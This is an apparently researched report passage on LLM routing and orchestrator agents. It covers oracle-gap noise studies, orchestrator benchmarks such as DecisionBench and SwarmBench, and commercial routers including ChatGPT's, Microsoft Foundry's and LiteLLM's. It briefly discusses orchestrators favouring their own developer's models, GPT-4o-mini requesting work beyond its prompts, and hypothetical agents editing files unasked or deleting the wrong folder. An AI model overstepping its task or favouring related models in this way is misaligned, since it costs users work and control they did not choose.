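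The share of a router's oracle gap that comes from luck is larger for better routers. On MATH-500, the usual oracle scored 91.3 percent, including 3.54 points that no router can capture. A router that scored 80 percent would trail the oracle by 11.3 points, and those 3.54 points would be 31 percent of the gap. For a router that scored 85 percent, they would be 57 percent.

In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), Chen repeated the measurement on MATH-500 with three newer models. Two, Nvidia's Nemotron Nano and Nemotron Super, reason at length before answering, and both scored 96.1 percent. The third, Llama-3.3-70B, scored 76.2 percent. A router that knew each model's probability of answering each question correctly would have scored 97.4 percent, only 1.27 points more than always using Nano. The extra chances to get a correct answer added another 0.59 points. Asking Nano three times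 produced at least one correct answer as often as asking all three models once, so using different models added nothing beyond repeated attempts.

An oracle based on a single recorded answer from each of these models could have scored anywhere from 97.4 to 98.6 percent, depending on which answer Chen kept. That range is about as wide as the entire gain from perfect routing. However, such models already solve nearly all of MATH-500, and a router could still save money there by choosing the cheaper of two equally accurate models.

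Lu and colleagues tested whether noise could explain the gap between the oracle and the best router. They collected ten new answers from every model to each of the 5,000 test queries in Nine-by-30k, and counted a model as correct on a query only if most of its answers were correct. The oracle's accuracy fell from 82.7 to 81.7 percent, so its lead over the best router's original score shrank from 14.3 to 13.3 points, which left 93 percent of the gap.

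This is good evidence that lucky single answers don't account for most of that gap. In the example of ten models with a 10 percent chance each, none would normally get a majority of its answers right, so the oracle would no longer get credit for the question. But a majority vote can still exaggerate the score of the best possible one-model router. A model that is right 60 percent of the time will usually win the vote and count as fully correct, although a router that chose it would still fail on 40 percent of attempts. The check also still uses the best router's score from the original single answers. The true share of the gap that a router could close might be well below 93 percent.

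The two findings are compatible. Chen's estimates of up to 5.1 points are small enough, compared with the 13.3 points, to suggest that noise and real differences between models both contribute. Subtracting the estimates from the 13.3 points would not be valid, because they come from different models and questions.

How much the models in a pool really specialize probably depends on how they were developed. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) reports tests on model variants that received different amounts of extra training. Among lightly trained variants, sampling noise reproduced much of the apparent oracle gap, and no rule for combining the variants clearly beat using a single one. Stronger training on different datasets produced detectable specialization, and routing then gave some benefit, though only at some thresholds.

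### Task type as an explanation

Even when the differences between models are real, a learned router may not be needed. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, gave 294 questions in Korean, English and Hindi to 14 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The questions covered seven types of task, such as mathematics, coding and extracting facts from documents. Each model answered every question twice, with settings meant to make its answers repeatable, but 5.4 percent of the scores changed between runs.

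Lee counted an answer as correct only if the model was right both times. The best single model answered 245 questions correctly, and other models answered 29 of those it missed. A fixed table that assigned one model to each type of task recovered 21 of the 29. Assigning models by language as well recovered two more, which left six for a learned router to find. Another version of the table, which Lee adopted, answered 262 questions correctly for $3.33 per run, while the best single model cost $7.69.

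These results support the idea that a router can get much of its benefit from sorting questions into a few broad categories. But Lee built the table from the same 294 questions used to test it. With 14 models to choose from and 42 questions per type, some of the winners were probably lucky and would do worse on new questions. The questions for each type of task also came from a single source, so the table may have matched models to the quirks of particular datasets instead of to types of task.

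Lu and colleagues found contrary evidence. Within individual domains of Nine-by-30k, the best router still trailed the oracle by 6.5 points in mathematics and 15.6 points in reading and question answering. Those domains are much broader than Lee's categories, because each combines many datasets. But breadth is harder to blame for the result from LLMRouterBench, where even choosing the best model for each individual dataset left a substantial gap to the oracle. Lee used stronger models and a stricter rule for correct answers, which may account for part of the difference.

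The gap most plausibly has three parts. Some of it is luck, some follows broad categories that a simple table could use, and some comes from repeatable differences that current routers can't predict from the text of a query. The studies disagree about the proportions, which probably vary with the pool of models and the questions.

### Consequences for which models get the work

If a router is barely able to predict which model will succeed on a particular query, it will send most queries to the models that do best on average, or best on average after subtracting cost. A trait that slightly raises a model's average could then greatly increase its share of the work. For example, if two models are equal except that one double-checks its answers and scores a point higher, a router that ignores cost might send that model nearly every query.

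First place can also depend on small details of the test. Lee scored the same answers by seven rules and also compared the models in each language separately. Five models came first in at least one of these comparisons, never by more than 2.7 percent of the questions. A router that sends most of its work to the apparent winner could therefore be favoring a model because of a scoring rule or an unusually good run.

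Some kinds of excess work already lower a model's score. Of the 45,000 answers that Chen collected from the three newer models, 31 ran to the limit of 65,536 tokens, and all of them counted as wrong. Most ended in an exact loop, which suggests a breakdown in text generation rather than an open-ended goal. Wrong answers were also much longer than correct ones. Nano's wrong answers had a median length of 9,924 tokens, compared with 1,833 for its correct answers. A router that watched partial attempts, as Lu and colleagues suggest, could treat unusual length as a warning, but this would also count against careful work on a hard problem, as ZeroRouter's length estimates do.

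None of these benchmarks tests whether a router could detect a disposition, such as a tendency to stop when the job is done. Most of their questions call for a single answer. LLMRouterBench includes SWE-bench and τ²-Bench, in which a model has to act, but its labels still record success on the task. Although routers predict correctness poorly, they might more easily learn a habit that a model shows on almost every task, because they are already fairly good at learning what stays the same from query to query. But they would need training data on which models stopped when they had finished, which these benchmarks don't provide.

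## What untrained orchestrator agents choose by

Many orchestrators have no training in delegation. A developer gives a general-purpose language model a list of other models and some instructions, and the model decides which to call. Its choices depend on the instructions, any descriptions of the candidates, and whatever it learned about them in general training.

### Asking for the best result at the lowest cost

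Su and colleagues decided to train their own orchestrator because of a pilot they ran. They gave 300 problems from Humanity's Last Exam to GPT-5 and Qwen3-8B and let each call GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-32B or Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They told both models to get the best results at the lowest cost. Qwen3-8B called GPT-5, the strongest model on the list, in 73 percent of cases. GPT-5 called either itself or GPT-5-mini in 98 percent.

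Neither pattern is plainly a mistake, though Su and colleagues treat both as biases. A weak model may be right to send exam problems to the strongest model available. Half the models on the list came from OpenAI, so GPT-5 would have picked an OpenAI model about 50 percent of the time even by choosing at random, and GPT-5-mini is a reasonable choice for saving money. The pilot can't separate a preference for OpenAI's models from a preference for strong or cheap ones.

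Their main experiment is more informative because it also measured the results. The table below shows how often five orchestrators called other models, averaged over three benchmarks. It also shows their scores on Humanity's Last Exam with only basic tools and with the other models added.

| Orchestrator | Calls to GPT-5 per task | Calls to GPT-5-mini | Calls to other models | Score with basic tools | Score with models added |
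|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 0.2 | 35.1% | 21.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 19.8% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 6.2 | 0.3 | 3.6 | 14.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.0 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 4.7% | 30.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.8 | 0.0 | 6.6 | 4.6% | 19.7% |

GPT-5 did much worse when it could delegate, which Su and colleagues attribute to its tendency to call GPT-5-mini. Delegation cut GPT-5's average cost across the exam and FRAMES from 30.2 to 17.8 cents, but few users who asked for the best result would have accepted the loss of accuracy. The other four orchestrators improved, and three of them relied mainly on GPT-5. The simplest explanation is that delegation helps or hurts depending on whether it moves work to a stronger or weaker model.

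Not every orchestrator preferred its own model family. Llama-3.3-70B called another copy of itself 4.8 times per task, more often than it called any other model, but both Qwen orchestrators called GPT-5 far more often than they called the Qwen models in the pool.

### Giving orchestrators more information

*DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether orchestrators choose better when they know more about the other models. Each of 11 models from seven developers acted as the orchestrator, with the other ten as its peers. The tasks came from GAIA, τ-bench (customer service for an airline and a shop) and BFCL (calling software functions correctly). An orchestrator could do the work itself or hand a subtask to a peer, up to ten times per task. The peer saw the text of the subtask but none of the earlier work. The experiment covered 23,375 task attempts.

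Every orchestrator's prompt stated that cost and latency mattered. Orchestrators with information about their peers also had instructions to delegate when a peer had a materially higher pass rate, but not when the quality gain was smaller than the added cost. These instructions are close to a router's formula written in words, except that the orchestrator has to work out the quality gain and added cost itself.

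Gao and colleagues compared five levels of information. At the lowest, the orchestrator knew only its peers' names. In three others, the prompt described every peer, and the orchestrator could look up fuller profiles. The descriptions drew on public sources in one condition, measured results in another, and summaries by two language models from outside the pool in the third. In the last condition, the prompt contained no descriptions, but the orchestrator could look up the profiles with measured results.

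To judge each choice, a program inferred which of seven skills, such as information retrieval or numerical computation, the orchestrator had mainly been using before the call. The best-suited peer was the one with the highest pass rate for that skill on a separate set of tasks. A random choice among ten peers would pick the best-suited one about 10 percent of the time.

| Information about peers | Calls scored | Best-suited peer chosen | Calls per GAIA task | Average score on GAIA |
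|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 339 | 14.2% | 0.41 | 40.7% |
| Public sources, in the prompt | 227 | 7.5% | 0.28 | 39.5% |
| Measured results, in the prompt | 250 | 20.8% | 0.31 | 40.3% |
| Language models' summaries, in the prompt | 233 | 15.5% | 0.29 | 39.3% |
| Measured results, on request only | 122 | 29.5% | 0.19 | 40.8% |

Orchestrators that had to look up the measured results chose the best-suited peer about twice as often as those that knew only names. Gao and colleagues suggest that a long list in the prompt encourages orchestrators to react to familiar names instead of reading the profiles. That is plausible, but the difference between 20.8 and 29.5 percent could be due to chance with samples of this size.

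Although the orchestrators' choices changed, no condition moved the average score across the three benchmarks by more than about one percentage point, and none of the differences was statistically significant. One reason is that orchestrators seldom delegated. On τ-bench, they made only 89 calls in 7,260 attempts. Another possible reason is that the best-suited peer was only slightly better than the next few. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked fifth of the 11 models at calling tools in the correct format, with a pass rate of 79 percent.

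The figures on peer choice also cover a narrow range of behaviour. The averages imply roughly 930 calls in the names-only condition, so the 14.2 percent figure covers only about a third of them. In the other four conditions, 688 of the 832 scored calls concerned one skill, calling tools in the correct format. Gao and colleagues add that a few orchestrators that delegated often, such as Gemini 3 Flash, dominate the totals.

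Orchestrators reacted differently to the same information. Gemini 3 Flash's score on GAIA rose from 40.6 to 57.1 percent when it could look up its peers' results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 started at 31.6 percent and lost between 4.5 and 6.8 points in every condition that gave it more information. Each combination ran only once, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

Gao and colleagues also estimated what they call an optimistic upper bound on the gains from delegation. If every task had gone to the peer with the highest pass rate for the task's main skill, and that peer had succeeded at that rate, scores would have been 27 points higher on GAIA, 15 on τ-bench and 31 on BFCL. Even if the true gains were much smaller, these orchestrators would still have been passing up useful help.

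### Preference for the same developer

DecisionBench also recorded how often an orchestrator called a model from its own developer. In a pool of *N* models, of which *k* come from that developer, a random choice among the peers would pick one of them with probability

(k − 1) / (N − 1)

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek each had two models in the pool of 11, so an orchestrator from one of these developers, choosing at random among the other ten models, would pick its developer's other model 1 time in 10. The remaining three developers had one model each, so their orchestrators could not choose another model from the same developer.

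GPT-5.5 showed the strongest preference for its sibling, choosing GPT-5.4 in 19 of 52 calls, or 3.65 times as often as the five or so expected by chance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose its sibling at 1.85 times the chance rate, but it made only 27 calls. Five went to its sibling, compared with an expected 2.7, and random selection would produce five or more about one time in eight. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 594 calls each, chose their siblings at 1.48 and 1.53 times the chance rate. These preferences are much smaller than GPT-5.5's, but luck is a less likely explanation for them than for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Anthropic's models showed no clear preference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose its sibling less often than chance, at 0.70 times the chance rate.

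Gao and colleagues compare this to language models' known tendency to favour their own answers when they act as judges. The comparison with chance overstates the case for such a bias, because a competent orchestrator wouldn't choose at random. If GPT-5.4 suited many of GPT-5.5's subtasks, choosing it often would be good judgment. A fairer test would check how often orchestrators from other developers chose GPT-5.4 for the same subtasks, or hide the models' names. A later section describes experiments that change the displayed identity.

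Orchestrators from other developers sent a disproportionate share of their calls to Anthropic's and Google's models. Self-preference can't explain this. The orchestrators may have been responding to those models' reputation, which could be deserved.

Any real preference for models from the same developer would give some models work for reasons unrelated to their behavior. If one developer's model became the most common orchestrator, that developer's other models would get more work whether or not they stopped when a job was done, and their habits would become more common as a result.

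### Popularity and remembered reputation

Smirnova, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) show the influence of reputation more directly in *Cost-Aware Model Orchestration for LLM-based Systems*. They studied JARVIS, a system in which a language model picks specialist models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. The orchestrator, GPT-4o-mini, had 26 candidates for tasks such as image captioning and object detection.

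By default, JARVIS gives the orchestrator the number of "likes" each candidate has from the website's users. Given 1,000 images to caption, GPT-4o-mini always chose ViT-GPT2, which had 219 likes, the most of any candidate for the job. The base version of BLIP, another captioning model, had 44 likes, but it was more accurate (0.315 against 0.284, on a measure of overlap with captions written for comparison) and used slightly less energy. GPT-4o-mini mentioned likes in 87 percent of its explanations. However, JARVIS's default method gives priority to models with more likes, so GPT-4o-mini was partly doing what the system's designers wanted.

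When Smirnova and colleagues removed the likes and download counts, GPT-4o-mini chose the detection model DETR-ResNet-101 for 99.8 percent of the object detection jobs. Its stated reason was that this model generally performs better than the smaller DETR-ResNet-50. The descriptions contained no such comparison, so the claim must have come from GPT-4o-mini's training. The claim was correct, since the larger model scored 71.3 percent and the smaller one 65.0 percent.

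For captions, GPT-4o-mini switched to the large version of BLIP in 97 percent of cases. This time the choice was poor, because the large version was less accurate than the base version and used 37 percent more energy. Both choices would make sense for an orchestrator that expects bigger models to be better, as they often are. For questions about images, GPT-4o-mini chose the same model with and without the likes, although another candidate was 12 points more accurate while using only a little more energy.

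A simple program with measured figures for accuracy and energy matched or beat both versions of the GPT-4o-mini selector on accuracy in every kind of job, by as much as 11.9 points, depending on its energy limit. It took 7.2 milliseconds per choice, compared with 4.5 seconds for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini is a small and fairly old model, and a newer one might have learned more about the candidates in training. But it would still lack information about any model released after its training, unless somebody supplied it.

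Reputation therefore rewards good habits slowly. Suppose a developer releases a coding agent that reliably stops once the tests pass. Orchestrators that rely on memory would have no reason to choose it until people had written about that habit and newer orchestrators had learned from what they wrote. Popularity counts can add to the delay. If automated calls raise a model's download count and orchestrators treat downloads as a sign of quality, an early leader can keep its lead after better models appear.

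GPT-4o-mini also asked for more work than its prompts required. It turned 99.2 percent of the object detection requests into two jobs, detecting the objects and then answering a question about the image. Those requests had an accuracy of 20.1 percent and used 37.5 joules on average. When it asked only for detection, accuracy was 68.2 percent and average energy use was 18.2 joules. The comparison is rough, because only about 35 of the 5,000 requests were handled as detection alone, and they may have been unusually clear. But the extra work came from the orchestrator's plan, so choosing a subagent that stops on time would not have prevented it.

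### Stated trust and actual bets

In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) give developers a reason to doubt an orchestrator's own description of how it chooses candidates, although asking for one is the easiest method. In mid-2024 they asked eight models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to rate their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm, from 1 to 100, for 27 tasks such as diagnosing a disease or recommending a film. All eight gave the human higher average ratings, by 5 to 31 points.

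The same models then chose between a human expert and an algorithm. The prompt showed ten past predictions by each, with the actual outcomes. One had been right 90 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. The model had to bet $100 on which would get the next case right. The human was the better predictor in half of the trials, so a perfect selector would have bet on the algorithm half the time. When the task was predicting students' performance, the models bet on the algorithm 69.9 percent of the time. Even for heart disease, where the imbalance was smallest, they chose the algorithm in 52.8 percent of trials and the human in 34.6 percent, and expressed no preference in the rest.

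Most of the models were more likely to recognize the better predictor when it was the algorithm. This held in 35 of the 48 combinations of model and task, and the reverse held in three. The imbalance disappeared when Bo and colleagues presented both predictors as algorithms, so the label affected the choice even though the prompt contained enough evidence to choose without it.

The pattern had changed by January 2026, when Bo and colleagues repeated the experiments with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer models chose the stronger predictor more reliably. Their bets still favored algorithms, but only slightly, and the effect was statistically borderline. Their average trust ratings were roughly even, but they rated the algorithm higher more often than chance would predict, so the gap between ratings and bets had slightly reversed.

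Betting on a medical prediction is very different from choosing a subagent to repair code, so these numbers don't carry over directly. But the problem with asking models what they value still applies, because a model that claims to value restraint in its subagents might not choose restrained ones. A test of one generation of models may also give the wrong answer for the next. So a developer would have to observe what the orchestrator chooses and repeat the test whenever the orchestrator changed.

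### Learning from earlier runs

An orchestrator can also use records of how its candidates did on earlier tasks. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten orchestrators that, like AOrchestra, create their own subagents and choose a model for each. These orchestrators can't use tools or answer questions themselves. The benchmark has 400 problems of eight kinds, including finding the cause of a software failure and writing a long survey from many papers.

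GPT-5.4 had the highest average score, 50.5 percent, and Qwen3-30B-A3B the lowest, 25.2 percent. All ten orchestrators chose from the same models for their subagents, so the difference came from how they divided the work, assigned it and combined the results. Higher spending often did not improve results, and on five of the eight kinds of problem, some of the cheaper runs did nearly as well as the best.

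At first, the orchestrators had only descriptions of the candidates based on public information. The researchers then used language models to analyze records of earlier runs and write three kinds of notes: general workflows, practical tips, and a profile of how each candidate model had performed. With these notes, GPT-5.4's score rose from 10.0 to 16.4 percent on software failures and from 48.2 to 54.7 on long surveys. Across four kinds of problem, the average score fell by 2.5 points without the profiles, 1.8 without the tips, and 1.2 without the workflows.

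The differences are small for a test with 50 problems of each kind, and the notes came from runs on the same benchmark. But the result fits the other experiments, in which orchestrators did better with measured results than with public descriptions. Such profiles, like ToolOrchestra's descriptions, could also mention whether a subagent kept working after it had found an answer, but these covered only quality, suitable uses, strengths and weaknesses.

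### A policy score and a bounded subtask

Two of these benchmarks contain what appears to be a limit on a candidate. DecisionBench's profiles include a score for complying with "domain policy", meaning the rules of the airline or shop whose customers the model is serving. A program finds the steps relevant to policy by searching the model's messages for phrases such as "not permitted" and "please confirm". The score is the share of tasks with such a step that the model completed successfully. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, scored 82 percent by completing nine of 11 such tasks.

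This measures a skill, so a model could earn a high score by refusing refunds that the airline's rules forbid and still pursue an open-ended goal whenever the rules allowed it. The results also can't show whether orchestrators valued that skill, because none of the 832 scored calls in the informed conditions concerned domain policy.

Other parts of the profiles come closer to describing conduct. The measured profiles list a model's average number of steps and cost per task, which could lead an orchestrator to avoid a peer that takes too long to finish. Grok-4, one of the two language models that wrote summaries, listed splitting tasks too finely and making redundant tool calls among Claude Opus 4.7's weaknesses. An orchestrator that read this might avoid Claude Opus 4.7 for a small job. The experiment didn't test whether any orchestrator avoided a model for these reasons, and the habits might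 come from poor planning rather than from a goal with no end point.

In SwarmBench, a language model grades the orchestrator's delegation using a rubric that includes whether the subtask is "bounded." This is a property of the assignment, so an orchestrator could earn full marks without knowing whether the model it chose would stop when the subtask was done.

DecisionBench's orchestrators could also set a dollar budget for each call. An orchestrator that relies on this limit has less reason to consider which peers would stop on their own.

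## What deployed routers optimize and who sets the criteria

Companies that sell routers mostly describe them as balancing answer quality against cost, and some also mention speed. They differ more in how much control they give customers. One product has published weights and names the chosen model in every response, while another keeps even the names of the models secret. A seller's description is weaker evidence than a research paper's formula because outsiders usually can't check it, but it shows what the company expects customers to want from a router.

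### ChatGPT's router from GPT-5 to GPT-6

OpenAI added a router to ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. According to the *GPT-5 system card*, a fast model answered most questions and a slower reasoning model handled harder ones. The router chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". When a user reached a usage limit, smaller versions of the two models took over.

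OpenAI kept training the router on when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. It did not publish the weight of each signal or say how much the cost of the slower model counted. Model switches are also hard to interpret, because a user may switch to the reasoning model after a wrong answer or away from it because a recipe took a minute to arrive.

Outsiders knew little about how these routers worked. William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that the idea of combining several models dated from around 2018, and that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4 had also used a router.

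OpenAI soon gave users more control. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* describes a new menu with those three options and the return of GPT-4o, an older model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still expected most people to want Auto.

In December 2025 OpenAI removed the router for free users and subscribers to its $5 plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, citing WIRED, reports that the change affected hundreds of millions of people. The router had chosen a model for each message, but now OpenAI's staff set one default for all these users, GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series.

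Other paying customers kept automatic switching for longer, though OpenAI moved the control for it. Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's March note about moving the option into a "Configure" menu. TechRadar found it turned on by default. By June, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT could still send a complex request to the reasoning model when a user had selected Instant. Users could turn this off, but ChatGPT didn't always show the switch if the reasoning was brief.

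OpenAI retired automatic switching for Plus and Pro, its main paid plans for individuals, on September 14, 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* give no reason. ChatGPT can still switch models for safety purposes, which the next section covers. Users of these plans now choose how long the model should think. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, one model, GPT-6 Sol, provides every level from Instant to Extra High, and only the Pro level uses GPT-6 Astra. This is close to OpenAI's 2025 plan to eventually combine the fast and slow models into one. Free users have a "Think" button, which makes a smaller model reason for longer but doesn't give them a stronger one.

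ChatGPT still made some choices automatically in November 2026. In workspaces on the Business plan, it can add reasoning while Instant is selected, unless the user changes the "Higher intelligence" setting. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* warns that this may use up the user's reasoning allowance even though the menu still shows Instant. In June, automatic switches had not counted toward the limits on Thinking. For large organizations and universities, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* says that Instant no longer switches by itself unless the workspace has a special set-up for medical questions. Their administrators decide which models each member can use.

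Usage limits also trigger automatic model changes. On the $200 Pro plan, a subscriber who uses up the weekly allowance for GPT-6 Pro gets GPT-5.6 at the Medium thinking level instead. This rule depends only on past use, so a hard problem may not go to the model best suited to it.

OpenAI added more orchestration while it was withdrawing the router. Since October 16, GPT-6 Pro has been able to run several agents on different parts of a task at once. Users can follow the agents' progress and open each finished part to see what the agent did, which gives them a better view of an agent's conduct than the 2025 router offered.

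### Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud routers

Microsoft's *model-router*, part of its Foundry platform for building AI applications, chooses from a much larger pool. In November 2026 its list had 43 models from seven developers, including 24 from OpenAI and ten from Anthropic.

Microsoft trained the router, which is not a language model, on hundreds of thousands of examples. It reads the whole request, including the conversation so far and any tool definitions, and predicts which model will do best. Microsoft says the router optimizes for quality, cost and latency. Customers can choose one of three modes. Cost mode strongly favours cheap models. Quality mode picks the best model for the prompt regardless of cost. Balanced mode, the default, considers both cost and quality.

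The modes work rather like three fixed values of λ, the weight on cost in a typical routing formula. Microsoft decides what "balanced" means, and the customer never sees the values. No mode puts speed first, so a customer who mainly wants quick answers would have to limit the pool to fast models.

Microsoft also changes the default pool. In August 2026 it added Claude Opus 4.8 and the GPT-5.6 family and removed four end-of-life models, according to InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026). Customers with the default settings got the new pool automatically. If customers had chosen their own subset of models, the router leaves new models out until they add them.

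Christos Panagiotidis, a cloud engineer quoted in the article, warns that a new model may choose tools differently, use more tokens or refuse different requests, even though its responses arrive in the same format. He advises customers to treat a new pool like any other software update and compare the router's choices before and after. A new pool could remove traits that a customer relies on but never asked for. For example, if a company's agents finish promptly because of the model behind them, they could stop doing so after the pool changes, without anyone at the company choosing this.

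Microsoft also treats the smallest context window in the pool as the limit for the whole router, and a longer prompt succeeds only if the router happens to pick a model with enough room. Adding one model with a small context window can therefore cause long requests to fail. Many customers also get fewer models than the published list shows, because they must deploy Anthropic's models separately before the router can choose them.

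Every response includes the name of the model that produced it, and a monitoring page shows what share of the customer's traffic goes to each model. A customer who dislikes a choice can call a specific model directly next time. There is less evidence on whether the router chooses well. InfoQ found no figures for accuracy, cost or delay in Microsoft's August announcement, though Microsoft provides free software that customers can use to measure all three on their own requests. InfoQ also points out that Microsoft charges for the router to read each prompt, on top of the chosen model's price.

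Amazon Web Services (AWS) released its router for general use in April 2025. *Amazon Bedrock Intelligent Prompt Routing is now generally available* (2025) says that customers can choose any two models from one family, such as two of Anthropic's Claude models, and set the criterion for choosing between them. The customer picks one as the "fallback". The router predicts the quality of both models' answers and uses the other model only if it predicts that the other model's answer will be better by a margin the customer sets.

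For example, suppose the margin is 10 percent and the router predicts a quality of 0.70 for the fallback. The request stays with the fallback if the router predicts 0.72 for the other model, but goes to the other model if it predicts 0.85. A customer who makes the cheaper model the fallback can save money by raising the margin. AWS's *Understanding intelligent prompt routing in Amazon Bedrock* describes the aim as the best combination of quality and cost, but the only number the customer sets is this difference in quality. Cost seems to affect routing mainly through the choice of fallback.

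AWS's router chooses between two models from the same family, so it can't move work between developers. It also can't learn from results in the customer's own application. If a team found one of the two models editing files unasked, it would have to replace that model because it couldn't teach the router to avoid it. AWS names the chosen model in each response. In *Amazon Bedrock Intelligent Prompt Routing*, AWS claims savings of up to 30 percent with no loss of accuracy.

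### NVIDIA's Switchyard and Sakana's Fugu

NVIDIA released NeMo Switchyard, a free open-source router, in August 2026. It can switch models mid-task in response to tool results and errors. According to Shivam, developers can tune it for quality, latency and cost. NVIDIA says that in its own tests Switchyard kept the accuracy of a leading model at roughly a third of the cost of using Claude Opus 4.8 alone. Nobody has independently audited that figure. The comparison also favors Switchyard, because a team that already used a mid-priced model for most of its work would save less.

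NVIDIA's earlier example, *LLM Router*, gives developers even more control. They supply the pool of models and can either have a small language model classify each request or train a neural network on their own data, in which case they also decide what counts as success. The router returns the name of a recommended model and leaves the application to call it, so the application can reject the recommendation before any work starts.

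Sakana AI's Fugu is at the other extreme. Customers use it as if it were a single model, while a coordinator assigns the work to several leading models. It grew out of TRINITY and the Conductor, whose training rewarded correct answers and did not factor in price. The consultancy Thoughtworks also describes Fugu as aiming for quality rather than savings, and approves. It reports that Fugu Ultra, the stronger version, scored 93.2 on LiveCodeBench, while the models it draws on scored in the high 80s. But the basic version scored ten points below Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer software repairs.

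Sakana's customers pay one rate, based on the most expensive model in the pool, so they save nothing when the coordinator picks a cheap model. If Sakana pays less for the call, it keeps the difference. It therefore has a financial reason to care about cost, even if its coordinator was never rewarded for saving money.

Sakana deliberately withholds which models handled a request, so customers can't check its router's choices. Thoughtworks objects that a team can't explain a sudden change in its product's behaviour if the router may have switched models without notice. It thinks the people who build an application should control routing, because they know which actions would be destructive. The objection is stronger for agents than for services that only answer questions. A reader can judge an answer without knowing which model wrote it, but if an agent deletes the wrong folder, the agent's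 owner needs to know which model to exclude.

### LiteLLM's published weights

LiteLLM makes software that lets an application call many companies' models in the same way. The company is unusually open about the criteria used by its adaptive router, which is still a test version. By default, the router gives quality a weight of 0.7 and cost a weight of 0.3. The operator, meaning whoever runs the software for an organization, can change these weights as long as they add up to 1. LiteLLM's *Adaptive Router* suggests 0.3 for quality and 0.7 for cost if the operator mainly wants to save money, and 0.9 and 0.1 if the operator will not compromise on quality.

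The effect of these weights depends on how the router scales cost. Suppose that quality runs from 0 to 1, and that the cheap model has a cost score of 0 and the expensive one a cost score of 1. At the default weights, the router chooses the expensive model only if its estimated quality is higher by more than 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. With weights of 0.9 for quality and 0.1 for cost, the lead only has to exceed about 0.11. With 0.3 for quality and 0.7 for cost, the router never chooses the expensive model. An operator who doesn't know the cost scale can't tell from the weights how much quality the router will give up to save money.

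The router gives latency no weight. LiteLLM lists this as a known limitation and notes that a slow model can still be chosen. The router would not penalize an agent for spending ten extra minutes rechecking its work, though it might penalize the agent for the extra tokens.

The router sorts requests into seven types, including writing, factual lookup and code generation, and keeps a separate quality estimate for each model on each type. The initial estimates come from the operator, who labels each model as budget, mid-range or frontier and can list its strengths. In LiteLLM's example, one model starts with an estimated quality of 0.95 on analytical reasoning and another with 0.5. After about ten requests per model, the estimates depend mainly on observed results.

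The "observed results" are phrases in users' messages. A simple text-matching program searches these messages for signs of satisfaction. In LiteLLM's example, the message "perfect, that worked. thanks!" counts in the model's favour, but no person or language model checks whether the code worked. The matching favours English, and a user who takes a correct answer and leaves without replying may give the router no signal.

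This measure of success suits conversations better than delegation. When an orchestrator sends a subtask to a subagent, the "user" is another program, which may never say thank you or may say it every time regardless of the result. The measure also misses unrequested edits that the user doesn't notice.

The router counts at most 200 observations for each model and type of request, and doesn't yet give older ones less weight. Its estimate may therefore adapt slowly, or not at all, when a developer updates a model. The operator can look up every estimate and the number of observations behind it, which helps explain why the router does or doesn't choose a model. Each response names the chosen model, and an application can require a minimum tier for a request regardless of cost.

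### Abnormal's one-cent prompt

Abnormal, an email security company, chooses models with a written prompt instead of a formula. Its coding agent, Nora, receives requests from Abnormal's engineers through tools such as Slack and GitHub, and from automated feedback. Before each session, a language model that Abnormal calls the judge reads the request and some information about the related code change. The judge chooses a model and how much reasoning that model should do. It then starts the matching harness, which is Codex for OpenAI's models and Claude Code for Anthropic's. Each decision costs about one cent.

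The prompt instructs the judge to choose the model that gives the best value for money on the job. The judge has a profile of each preferred model's strengths and relative cost, and tries to avoid paying for ability the request won't use. A small formatting correction can go to a cheap model even if it is part of a 6,000-line change. The judge gives a one-line reason for every choice, and engineers can always choose a model themselves.

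Abnormal compared a recent sample of Nora's runs with a sample from before the router, when Nora used a leading model by default. The average model cost per attempt fell by 68 percent and the median by 87 percent. The agent's median working time fell from 36.4 to 11.3 minutes. Abnormal thinks the average slightly understates the saving because the recent sample includes trials of new models and requests for which engineers chose the model.

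These are the company's own figures, and the two samples were not matched. Nora may have received easier requests in the later period, or its tools and the models' prices may have changed. Sending every request to a mid-priced model, with no judge, might also have achieved part of the saving. Only a trial that randomly assigned requests to the router, the old default and a cheaper default could separate these explanations.

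Abnormal gives no before-and-after figures for quality, so the comparison also can't show whether the work stayed equally good. An attempt is one execution of a request, and if a cheap attempt fails, the request may need another. If the average cost per attempt fell from $10 to $3.20, the saving would disappear once a finished job took a little over three times as many attempts as before. Nothing suggests that this happened, but cost per accepted change would be a better measure than cost per attempt.

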